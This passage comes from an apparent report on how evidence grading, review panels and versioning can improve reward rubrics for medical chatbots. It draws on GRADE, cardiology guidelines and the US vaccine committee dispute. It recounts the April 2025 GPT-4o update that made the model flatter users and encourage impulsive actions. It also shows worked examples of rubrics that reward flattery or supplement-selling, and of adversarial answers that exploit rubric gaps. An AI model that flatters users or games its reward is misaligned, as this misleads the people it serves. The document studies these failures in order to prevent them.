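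4. Imprecision. The studies are too small to pin the effect down. Under *Core GRADE 2* (2025), a panel lowers the rating if the plausible range crosses the smallest difference that patients would care about.
5. Publication bias. Researchers or companies may have left unfavourable results unpublished.

Publication bias can be severe. Guyatt and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the regulator judged positive. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had been positive. Anyone who learned about these drugs from journals, as a language model largely would, would therefore find 48 trials presented as favourable and three as unfavourable.

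Rating the evidence can also change the estimate. A review of corticosteroids for pneumonia found six trials at high risk of bias, with 359 patients, in which the drugs shortened hospital stays by an average of 4.4 days. In three sounder trials, with 1,288 patients, the drugs shortened stays by an average of 1.0 day. The reviewers used only those three trials and, because the trials had no serious flaws, did not lower their certainty rating for risk of bias.

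A panel can raise the rating of observational evidence above low if the studies are well conducted and the effect is large. It considers raising the rating by one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two levels if it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which justifies an increase of one level. A panel can also raise the rating when larger doses go with larger effects, but this pattern can mislead. Studies once linked coffee to pancreatic cancer and found more cancer among people who drank more coffee. Smoking explained the link, because heavy smokers also drank a lot of coffee.

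### From certainty to strength

The strength of a recommendation is how firmly a panel advises an action. According to *Core GRADE 7* (2025), the main considerations are the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and what patients value. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and fairness are secondary, and matter most when a panel is advising a whole health system. A recommendation is strong if the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad, and conditional (also called weak) if the balance is less clear. A strong recommendation normally requires high or moderate certainty.

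Certainty is therefore only one of the factors that determine a recommendation's strength, and the others can change the advice even when the evidence stays the same. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, describe a panel on blood-thinning drugs that assumed patients would accept three serious stomach or bowel bleeds to avoid one stroke. Suppose that a drug prevents 10 strokes per 1,000 patients and causes 20 such bleeds, and that everyone is sure of both figures. Under the panel's assumption, patients would accept up to 30 bleeds to avoid 10 strokes, so the drug is worthwhile. But for a patient who dreads both equally, it does more harm than good. Further trials wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke.

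If a panel published only one combined grade, a reader couldn't tell whether a weak recommendation reflected poor trials or a close trade-off. The reader therefore wouldn't know whether to watch for better trials or ask the patient what they prefer.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

Panels often give firm advice when they are unsure of the effects. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined the organisation's guidelines from 2007 to 2012. The 43 guidelines that used GRADE to rate both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendations contained 456 recommendations. Of the 289 strong ones, 160 (55%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Methodologists call such recommendations discordant.

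GRADE allows them in five situations. What the five have in common, according to MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, is that the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. The examples come from the same guidance:

| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A life-threatening illness and a treatment that may help | Oseltamivir for avian influenza | For |
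| Uncertain benefit, well-established harm | Azathioprine with prednisone for a scarring lung disease | Against |
| Benefits that seem equal, with one option clearly safer or cheaper | Antibiotics instead of radiotherapy or surgery for an early stomach lymphoma | For the antibiotics |
| Benefits known to be equal, with one option possibly more harmful | Certain newer blood thinners for women planning a pregnancy | Against |
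| A possible catastrophe | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against |

Alexander, Brito and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence (study quality)*, checked the 160 discordant recommendations against this list. Only 25 fitted. In another 33, the reviewers thought the panel had underrated its evidence, which deserved moderate or high certainty. Another 29 were good practice statements, advice so clearly sensible that grading it serves no purpose. The remaining 73, about a quarter of all the strong recommendations, should have been conditional. That is a real failure, but a much smaller one than if the whole 55% had been unjustified.

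American heart guidelines appear to do worse. In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) found 232 strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence in 12 guidelines, and judged that 206 met none of the five exceptions. However, one of their examples of an inappropriate recommendation advises doctors to calculate a patient's individual risks before a heart valve procedure and discuss them with the patient. Few people would object to that, so the 206 probably include much harmless advice as well as overconfident claims about treatments.

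Panels could prevent this confusion by naming the exception they rely on. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, an audit of eight national guidelines, found that most of their discordant recommendations fit one of the five situations, but this was not stated in any of the guidelines. A generator given such a guideline would get a firm instruction and a low certainty rating, with no explanation of how the two are compatible.

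Good evidence is scarce even in cardiology, a specialty with many large trials. American heart guidelines grade evidence on their own scale. Level A means several randomised trials or a meta-analysis, level B means a single randomised trial or non-randomised studies, and level C means expert opinion, case studies or customary care. Tricoci, Allen and colleagues (2009), in *Scientific Evidence Underlying the ACC/AHA Clinical Practice Guidelines*, found that 314 of the 2,711 recommendations then current (11.6%) were at level A and 1,246 (46%) were at level C. The guideline on heart valve disease had one level A recommendation out of 320.

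Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*. The share at level A had fallen to 8.5% of 2,930 recommendations, as Physician's Weekly reported. Level C had also fallen, to 41.5%, while level B had grown from 42% to 50%. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, which covers guidelines from 2013 to 2024, attributes about a third of the American recommendations and half of the European ones to expert opinion.

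A developer who accepted only criteria with top-level evidence would have to discard nine in ten of these recommendations. But taking weights directly from the strength of the advice would also be a mistake. Of the 1,305 recommendations in the highest class in 2009, 245 were based on the best evidence (level A) and 481 on expert opinion (level C). A generator that gave them all its maximum weight would therefore give it to about twice as many recommendations based on expert opinion as on the best evidence.

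### One number for two judgements

A weight of 8 could mean that a criterion is important and well supported, or that it would be extremely important if it were true. The effect on training is the same in both cases.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about bleeding haemorrhoids, and a generator writes three criteria:

| Criterion | Original weight | Weight after a discount for weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
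| Recommends a flavonoid supplement | 8 | 4 |
| Tells the patient to have a doctor check the bleeding | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests eating more fibre | 2 | 2 |

The 8 is understandable, because trials of flavonoids report large reductions in bleeding and pain. But there are only 11 trials, with 40 to 234 participants each, and industry sponsored them all. Guyatt and colleagues use these trials to illustrate when a panel should suspect publication bias. This example assumes that a panel also finds other flaws and rates the certainty as low, and that the other two criteria are sound.

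One answer recommends only the supplement, and another omits it but covers the doctor and the fibre. With the original weights, the first answer scores 8/15 (0.53) and the second 7/15 (0.47). If the weak criterion counts for half, the scores become 4/11 (0.36) and 7/11 (0.64). The second answer scores higher whenever the weak criterion's weight is cut by more than an eighth.

When the training algorithm compares only these two answers, it rescales their scores from 0.53 and 0.47 to +1 and −1. Training then favours the answer that sells a supplement to someone who is bleeding, and discourages the one that sends them to a doctor, as strongly as if the original scores had been far apart.

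The discount of one half is only an illustration, and GRADE contains no such multiplication. Andrews and colleagues say that panels must use judgement to combine the factors. A fixed discount would also fail where GRADE permits strong advice on weak evidence. If a rubric deducts 8 points for recommending testosterone to a man with prostate cancer, halving the penalty because the harm is unproven would leave a deduction of only 4 points for a dangerous answer. Likewise, a criterion about calling an ambulance shouldn't lose points because no trial has compared calling one with staying at home.

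Lowering the weight may not achieve what the developer wants. If the answers in a group differ only in whether they recommend the supplement, the algorithm cancels out the size of the weight, and a criterion worth 1 point has the same effect as one worth 8. Rewriting the criterion is more reliable. Lima and colleagues say that a conditional recommendation calls for a conversation about what the patient wants, so the criterion could read "mentions flavonoids as an option and says that the benefit is uncertain". A chatbot that learns this will describe the state of the evidence instead of recommending the supplement, which it would still do if the developer only lowered the original criterion's weight.

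Developers could support such decisions by storing importance and certainty in separate fields, much as Med Evidence Bench does, and recording the reason for any exception. The training software still needs a single number, but someone can then see how the developer arrived at it and change either field without affecting the other.

### A generator that grades its sources

*GAPS* (2025), by Chen, Sun and colleagues at Peking University People's Hospital and the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a generator that imitates a GRADE panel. The generator writes rubrics for testing medical chatbots, not training them. The published sample has 92 lung cancer questions and 1,691 criteria.

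The generator works from a fixed library of an American lung cancer guideline, the papers it cites, the papers those cite, and one further round of references. It frames each question as a guideline panel would, then searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomised trials and observational studies, in that order. If it finds too little, it relaxes the question in a set order, for example by accepting a broader group of patients. It then summarises the evidence, notes how certain it is and why, and extracts criteria with their sources.

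The positive criteria fall into three tiers (must-have, should-have and nice-to-have), and the negative criteria fall into tiers based on how much harm the error could do. A critical error, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take, sets the whole score to zero. Failing an essential criterion in the Huawei system has the same effect.

However, a criterion's points depend only on its tier and not on its certainty note, so a must-have criterion counts the same whether it rests on several large trials or on an analogy with a different group of patients. In the sample, the generator wrote about as many must-have criteria for questions with incomplete or conflicting evidence (4.14 on average) as for factual questions (4.10). This warrants a closer look but does not prove overconfidence, because only seven questions had incomplete or conflicting evidence, and some of their criteria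 may properly require the chatbot to admit the uncertainty.

Searching guidelines first also departs from GRADE, in which a panel rates the studies themselves. An authoritative guideline can still give strong advice based on weak evidence, as World Health Organization guidelines did 160 times. Unless the generator also checks the trials behind a recommendation, it will copy the panel's confidence along with its advice.

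Five senior clinicians agreed with the automated judges in 90% of cases on whether answers met the criteria, but the paper does not compare the generator's certainty notes with a human panel's ratings. That comparison matters because the chatbots tested in *GAPS* did worst when evidence was thin. GPT-5 averaged 0.72 on factual questions but 0.45 on the seven uncertain ones, where the other four models scored below 0.35. Chen, Sun and colleagues describe answers that swung between overconfidence and vagueness. Newer models may do better, but a developer should check a model's ratings before trusting it to grade evidence.

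### When graders disagree

Human grading is not very reliable either, which is a serious objection to building on it. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge studies in which users of RoB 2, a leading tool for judging bias in trials, often disagreed with each other. They also describe three reviews that used different rules for calling a study high-risk: one required a single serious flaw, another two out of seven, and the third three out of eight. A study with two flaws would be high-risk under the first two rules but not under the third.

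Some of the disagreement comes from the method itself, which could easily leave two careful raters one level apart. On a question-and-answer page about *Core GRADE*, the McMaster University group CLARITY Research discusses a hypothetical review of two large trials in which a treatment appears to cut deaths by 12%, with a plausible range from a 25% reduction to a 13% increase. The group favours lowering the certainty by two levels for imprecision. But it says one level might be enough if the panel had already lowered the certainty for another reason, because the final rating should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts", meaning their overall impressions.

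In the World Health Organization audit, the outside reviewers would have rated the evidence moderate or high in 33 of the 160 discordant recommendations, about one in five, where the panel had rated it low or very low. This is not a general error rate, because the audit covered only strong recommendations with low ratings, where such mistakes are concentrated. In all 33, the two ratings fell on opposite sides of the line that normally separates strong from conditional advice.

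Agreement is better on some narrower questions. Yao and Ahmed independently judged whether discordant recommendations met one of the five exceptions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.74 for the heart guidelines and 0.81 for a set of cancer guidelines. These results suggest that raters make such judgements more consistently when they have a short list of defined cases, though they don't measure how well people agree on certainty.

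The stronger reply to the objection is that dropping the grades would not remove the judgement. Whoever sets a weight of 8 still makes some assumption about the evidence, and nobody can check that assumption. With a GRADE rating, a critic can see that the panel lowered the certainty for imprecision, look at the range and argue that the panel shouldn't have. For training, a developer could also replace the four levels with two, recording only whether certainty is at least moderate. Disputes over whether certainty is high or moderate would then stop mattering, but the 33 cases show that disputes over whether it is at least moderate would remain.

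### Criteria about manners

Core GRADE covers comparisons between treatments, and GRADE was never meant for criteria such as "addresses the user politely" or "keeps the answer short". Rating the evidence for politeness "very low" would be silly, and it would be harmful if software then gave every criterion about manners less weight than those backed by trials.

Guideline panels face the same difficulty with advice such as discussing risks before an operation, and they handle it with good practice statements, which they leave ungraded. A developer could likewise mark some criteria as ungraded, so that nobody mistakes their weight for a claim about evidence. Without a limit, however, generators will apply this label to anything they can't support. A reasonable test is whether the opposite advice would be absurd. Politeness meets this test, since nobody would tell a chatbot to insult patients,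 but brevity doesn't, because someone who takes six medicines may need a long answer. A developer can investigate whether short answers help patients by giving people long and short versions and checking what they understood.

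## Review: who can reject a criterion before it is used

A developer might run that experiment and find that patients understand the short answers less well, but the criterion that rewards brevity will still shape the chatbot unless somebody can remove it. Review here means the power to reject a criterion before it is used in training.

Companies often use the word "review" for weaker arrangements. Consultation means asking for an opinion that the developer is free to ignore. Testing produces a result, but someone has to act on it to stop a criterion from being used. Sign-off records that a responsible person approved, which may only mean that they clicked a button at the end of a list of 400 criteria. All of these can be useful, but none amounts to review if training goes ahead even when the reviewer says no.

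### How medicine divides the work

Guideline developers check their recommendations in several layers because people with different backgrounds notice different mistakes. On a mixed panel, a methodologist may see that a trial was too small to support the advice, while a family doctor may know that no ordinary clinic could follow it. Patients can point out that the trials never measured what matters to them, such as whether they can climb the stairs. One patient among a dozen specialists may find it hard to speak up, so it probably helps that the 2011 standards also call for a patients' advocate or organisation.

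A formal vote stops the chair from announcing a consensus that several members don't share. Some panels use the Delphi method, in which members rate a proposal anonymously, see how the group's ratings are spread, and then rate it again. This makes it easier for a junior member to disagree with a famous one. But a vote measures only agreement, and unanimity among the European cardiologists about beta-blockers in 2009 would not have made the Dutch trials any more reliable.

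External reviewers and members of the public then comment on the draft. They may catch an error that everyone on the panel shares, or a consequence for a group that nobody on the panel represents. This is consultation, since the panel can publish over their objections. Their comments still carry some weight because the panel gives written reasons for rejecting them, which critics can cite if the advice later proves wrong.

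### The American vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), from one of the medical societies now suing the government, describes how the committee normally works. Working groups study the evidence and draft proposals. The full committee discusses them in public, considering benefits, harms and matters such as cost and feasibility, and then votes. The CDC's director decides whether to adopt the committee's recommendation.

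The committee formally only advises, but it had something close to a veto over changes because for decades the CDC had acted only on its recommendations. Several federal laws also refer to the committee by name. For example, private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to the patient, as Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee and Changes to Childhood* (2026) explains.

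On 27 May 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. According to the main court ruling on the affair, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), the government does not dispute that nobody consulted the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. On 9 June Kennedy removed all 17 committee members, which his department presented as a way to restore public trust in vaccines. He appointed the first replacements two days later. He also removed outside medical organisations, which he called special interest groups, from the committee's working groups.

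In September the new committee replaced the general recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines with one that leaves the decision to each patient and doctor. In December it voted 8 to 3 to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, for infants whose mothers have tested negative for the virus.

The largest change bypassed the committee. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director approved a schedule that cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. Federal officials had drawn it up after the president ordered a comparison with other countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026), no vaccine was removed from the schedule, but several moved into categories for high-risk children or for individual decisions.

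The officials published their reasons, arguing that the United States recommended more doses than comparable countries, that public trust had fallen and that research on vaccine safety had gaps. These are legitimate subjects for a review, but the Congressional Research Service found that the officials' assessment contained almost no information about American health care and little about how much illness the diseases cause in the United States. It also notes that Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden chose different policies on rotavirus, although the disease had been about equally common in all four. Comparing countries therefore can't settle which schedule is right.

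The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 of the 15 current members and the new committee's votes. The order was preliminary, meaning he thought the plaintiffs were likely to win but had not finally decided the case. Federal law requires such committees to be fairly balanced, and he found that only six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families says that choosing members had previously taken about two years and involved applications, letters of recommendation and a detailed review by a steering committee.

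The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. Its lawyers stress in *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that the committee is mainly advisory and that its recommendations have no effect until the CDC's director adopts them. They had also argued that a court should block only as many appointments as it takes to correct an imbalance. *Defendants' Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026) mentions their argument that the medical groups have no right to challenge the appointments in court.

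It is also reasonable to argue that elected leaders need some way to change an expert committee's members, because voters can remove a government but not the committee. In the lower court, however, the government claimed very broad authority. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), a commentary that favours the plaintiffs, reports that the government's lawyer said yes when Murphy asked whether the CDC could recommend having lunch with someone who has measles instead of getting vaccinated.

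Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* that the appeals court heard both sides on 6 October. The government's lawyer said the order kept the committee from meeting, because the court might block any new members as well. The plaintiffs' lawyer called the order an important protection for public health. Chief Judge David Barron criticized the order, saying it didn't explain why the law allowed or justified blocking the appointees. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

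BioWorld (2026), a trade publication, disputes the government's claim that the court caused the paralysis. Kennedy could have appointed qualified replacements or convened the committee with its ex officio members. Instead, he tried to change its charter and appealed. The health department was accepting nominations for new members until the end of December.

Meanwhile, the lack of a working committee has caused problems of its own. The committee had cancelled two meetings by the time of the hearing. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, reported that federal vaccine advice had stalled even as the drug regulator approved a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults. The suspended votes included one in favour of clesrovimab, a new injection to protect infants against RSV, a lung infection. It is unclear whether that recommendation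 still stands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026).

The committee kept its name and its place in federal law. In January 2026 it had members who met and voted, but it had no part in rewriting the childhood schedule. Since March it has existed mostly on paper. The two sides disagree about whether it was doing its job between June and March. The 8 to 3 vote shows that members were willing to oppose each other, but it doesn't show that they knew the evidence.

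An AI developer could make a review panel ineffective in the same ways, and with much less public notice. A record that the panel approved a criterion is therefore of little use unless it also names the members, explains how they were chosen and lists what they have rejected.

### The sycophancy release

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, even though its testers had sensed a problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining this behaviour.

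Before release, the update went through automated tests, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some staff said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of these tests measured sycophancy.

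OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these doubts, but decided to rely on the users' reactions. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Testers who disliked the model's personality could only give an opinion, so OpenAI had consulted them, as defined above. The company later said its decision was wrong. It said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early trial for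 users willing to give direct feedback. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not promise the testers a veto.

The newsletter Interconnects points out that strange models are common during development, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them, and that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky. A company that treated every vague doubt as a veto would release very little, but it could delay a release briefly to investigate. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them and checked whether the previous version answered in the same way.

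Checking each change separately would not have been enough, since each had looked beneficial by itself. A rubric can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a user plans to leave a job and live on savings that will last two months. A blunt answer points out the danger and does nothing else, while a flattering one never mentions it:

| Criterion | Weight | Blunt answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
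| Warns that the savings will run out in two months | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Acknowledges the user's excitement | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Praises the user's initiative | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Expresses confidence in the user | +2 | Not met | Met |

If the rubric includes any two of the three criteria about encouragement, the blunt answer beats the flattering one by 5 points to 4. Adding the third puts the flattering answer ahead by 6 to 5, and training starts to favour flattery. A reviewer who reads the criteria one at a time has no reason to reject any of them. Someone has to look at the whole rubric, preferably with the answers it scores highest.

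### What physicians' criteria get wrong

A rubric can give misleading scores even when doctors write and vet its criteria. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) looked for design flaws in three medical tests, especially bundled criteria, which pack several requirements into one item. One of the tests was HealthBench Professional, whose criteria Kaul and Khurshid had compared with guidelines.

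Suppose a patient has a bad headache, and a criterion worth 6 points covers whether a chatbot asks about fever, a stiff neck and a rash. The chatbot asks only about fever. Its answer earns all 6 points if the criterion requires "at least one of the following" and none if it requires "all of the following". If the criterion is split into three worth 2 points each, the answer earns 2.

Dixit and Hosseini split bundled criteria in this way, dividing the points equally, and had the same judge rescore the same answers. On the affected conversations in HealthBench Professional, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the chatbot and the judge. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by about 19 points. If the judge had only become stricter or more lenient, both sets of scores would have moved in the same direction, so the wording must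 be the cause. The effect reverses for criteria that deduct points, and scores on a mental health test with many such criteria mostly rose after splitting.

The ranking of the six chatbots compared on HealthBench Professional did not change, so bundling may not matter to someone who only wants to know which chatbot is best. Training is more sensitive to bundling because the algorithm compares answers to a single prompt. Under "all of the following", an answer that asks about two symptoms gets no more credit than one that asks about none, so training on that criterion does not favor it. The paper did not test this, but it follows from how the reward works.

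Splitting a criterion isn't always an improvement. A physician may have intended a criterion to reward either giving the correct emergency number or telling the patient to go to the nearest emergency department, and an answer shouldn't lose half the points for doing only one. Dixit and Hosseini say clinicians would have to decide which version better reflects the quality of an answer. This is a good reason to have both a clinician and a measurement specialist review criteria, much as a guideline panel includes methodologists.

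Language models can help find such flaws, but they disagree about where the flaws are. When five models each examined the criteria in HealthBench Professional, their average agreement (where 0 is chance) about which items were flawed ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the type of flaw. The same models scored between 0.74 and 0.88 when they judged whether answers met the criteria, so a model can evidently judge answers consistently without being dependable at reviewing the criteria.

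The choice of model can decide the outcome of an automated review. One of the five models flagged 1.6% of the rubrics as easy to game, and another flagged 41.9%. A developer in a hurry could pick the model that flags fewer. Very strict review is not much use either. For 89% of the rubrics, a majority of the five models flagged the lack of a criterion that the conversation called for, which gives a human reviewer little idea where to start.

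Some of the objections may also be mistaken. The models flagged more than half of the criteria as misaligned or too rigid, a category that includes narrow requirements the prompt did not ask for. But a good doctor would tell the man with chest pain not to drive, even though he asked only about an antacid.

### Rubrics from clinicians and from a model

If doctors' criteria have so many flaws, a model might write equally good ones for much less money. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with 20 clinicians and 823 cases. The lead researcher works at Canvas Medical, which makes the program tested in the study. The program listens to consultations and updates patients' charts.

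For each case, two clinicians separately looked at three to five versions of the note, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. A judge then scored both notes three times. A rubric passed only if the lowest score for the best note was higher than the highest score for the worst. Of the 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Nearly half therefore failed to reproduce their author's preference reliably, although some of the failures may have been early drafts that the clinician later improved.

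OpenAI's o3 model also wrote a rubric for each case. The researchers used all the rubrics to rank notes from seven successive versions of the product. For the first four versions, the two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with the model's. For later versions, agreement was 0.42 to 0.46 between clinician and model and 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Excluding ties, two clinicians' rubrics put about seven in ten pairs of notes in the same order.

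This doesn't show that the model had become as good as a clinician. By then the product had improved so much that the median score was about 95%, and when most notes are nearly perfect, trivial differences decide their order. Shah and colleagues attribute the result partly to this effect and partly to better rubrics from the model. Every rubric also had to contain one criterion about completeness and one about not repeating information, which probably made agreement easier. The model's rubrics assessed whether a note was faithful to the conversation, not whether the medical decisions were right, so a model that writes them well may still write bad criteria about a clinical problem such as chest pain.

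The model's rubrics cost roughly a thousandth as much, but the researchers did not test them as they had tested the clinicians' rubrics. Developers could easily apply the same test. A clinician would pick the best and worst of a few answers, which takes less time than writing criteria, and software could reject any machine-written rubric that ranked them incorrectly. However, the test would not catch a rubric that reproduced the clinician's mistake.

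### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for answers that score well but shouldn't. Rubricon does this with deliberately bad answers, and RubricArmor, a method from October 2026, uses adversarial answers to expose gaps in a rubric before training.

The chest pain rubric has such a gap. An answer could tell the man to call the emergency services, explain that he may be having a heart attack and needs help quickly, warn him not to drive, and then suggest that he take his neighbour's heart pills while he waits. It would earn all 12 points, because no criterion penalises advice to take someone else's medicine. A reviewer who sees this answer will notice the problem much faster than one who reads only the five criteria.

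Attacks of this kind are good at finding missing criteria but much worse at finding false ones. If a model in 2010 had been asked to write a bad answer about preparing a heart patient for major surgery, it might well have left out the beta-blocker. A rubric based on the guideline would have given that answer a low score and appeared to work, so finding the error required someone to doubt the guideline itself.

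Automated screening of training data in general has a similar limit. A screen can miss harmful material that its designers did not foresee, so data that pass it may still be unsafe.

### What happens after a rejection

The review process needs to define what happens when a reviewer rejects a criterion, because simply deleting it can make training worse. Suppose a reviewer rejects the line in the chest pain rubric that deducts 4 points for suggesting an antacid, because the wording would also penalise an answer that mentions antacids only to warn against waiting. The objection is fair, but if the line is deleted, training no longer discourages the muddled answer that omits the emergency call, as the earlier calculation showed.

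It is safer to withhold the whole prompt from training until somebody has rewritten the criterion and checked the new scores. The same rule can apply to prompts that no reviewer has reached yet. With tens of thousands of criteria, losing a few hundred prompts for a week will rarely matter, unless they are the only ones that cover a particular emergency. Reviewers should check those prompts first.

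## Versioning: revising, expiring and withdrawing criteria

A criterion can pass review and still become wrong a year later because a new trial appears, a drug leaves the market or a disease changes. The developer then has to replace or remove it and find out what it has already influenced.

A version is a fixed text with its own identifier and date. HL7's *GIN McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Computable Guidelines* advises guideline developers to number their updates the way software companies do, as major, minor or patch changes, and to give every version a permanent identifier. Correcting a spelling mistake in a criterion would be a patch. Raising its weight from 2 to 5 would be a major change even if the wording stayed the same, because it can change which answers training favours. Replacing the judge can also change which answers training favours, so the record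 of a training run should include the judge's version.

An expiry date is the day a text lapses unless someone renews it. An older copy of WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19*, hosted on a Uruguayan government website, carries a notice that the guidance will expire two years after publication unless it is updated first. A withdrawal takes a text out of use at once. A rollback restores an earlier version of the rubric or the trained model. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o after releasing a version that was sycophantic.

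| Step | What it achieves | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Later answers are scored on better text | Old copies, and whatever training on the old text taught |
| Expiry date | Somebody has to look again by a known day | Errors that come to light before that day |
| Withdrawal | The criterion stops affecting rewards | Habits that models have already learned from it |
| Rollback of a model | Users get the earlier behaviour back | Faults that the earlier model shares |

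An expiry date is the crudest of these, but it works even when nobody is tracking new developments. A three-year limit on a beta-blocker criterion written in 2010 would have forced a review in 2013, a year before the European guideline changed.

### How long recommendations last

The three-year interval for checking guidelines comes from a small American study. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, Shekelle and colleagues (2001) checked 17 guidelines from one federal agency by surveying the original panel members and searching for newer evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the team couldn't reach a conclusion about the last. They estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years and one in ten after 3.6 years (plausible range 2.6 to 4.6). According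 to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, the three-year interval is based on the lower end of that range.

In its own report on the project, AHRQ (2002) put the same number of guidelines, seven, in a category called "withdraw", including those on heart failure, unstable angina and depression. A guideline belonged in this category if new evidence cast doubt on a single key recommendation or showed that one was missing, so much of a "withdrawn" guideline could still be good advice. A developer who applied this rule to rubrics would throw away dozens of sound criteria about heart failure because one was bad. It makes more sense to version and withdraw criteria individually.

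Mark Neuman and colleagues (2014) followed 619 individual recommendations from the highest class in 11 American heart guidelines into a later edition. According to Internal Medicine World Report, 495 (80%) were retained, 57 (9%) were downgraded or reversed, and 67 (11%) no longer appeared. Recommendations based on several randomised trials were the most likely to be retained.

Health Data Management's *Trials-Based Cardiac Best Practices Stand Test of Time* reports that new studies seldom seemed to explain the downgrades. More often, experts had apparently changed their minds about existing research. The study was not designed to find the reasons, so this is only suggestive, but an alert for new publications would miss every such change. With an expiry date, somebody would at least have to ask whether specialists still interpret the old trials in the same way.

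Recommendations about a new disease go out of date much faster. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations between March 2020 and August 2022, all from NICE, which writes guidelines for the English health service. Half had changed or gone within 739 days. Among recommendations about drugs, a quarter had changed or gone within 161 days and half within 335.

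In this study, recommendations based on quantitative evidence lasted the shortest time, a median of 321 days against 739 for those based on the committee's consensus. This looks like the opposite of Neuman's result. Part of the gap comes from the subject matter, since many of the consensus recommendations concerned how to organise services, but there is also a gap among recommendations about treatments alone (205 days against 354). The most likely explanation is that survival measures how long a text goes unrevised, not how long it stays correct. During the pandemic, new trials kept leading to updates of trial-based advice, but no new evidence tested the committee's opinions. A criterion that has gone unchanged for three years may therefore be either reliable or neglected.

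### The WHO's guideline on COVID-19 drugs

NICE's pandemic guidelines were living guidelines, in which developers keep searching for evidence and update individual recommendations as soon as something relevant appears. The World Health Organization used the same approach for its guideline on COVID-19 drugs. Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues (2020) describe the fourteenth version, from November 2023, in *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*, an article that The BMJ replaced with each update.

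A standing committee decides when an update is worthwhile, considering how much evidence there is and whether more is coming. More trial data on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, and a first trial of VV116, a new antiviral, helped prompt the fourteenth version. So did new estimates of how many patients are hospitalised and the panel's changed view of how large a benefit must be to matter.

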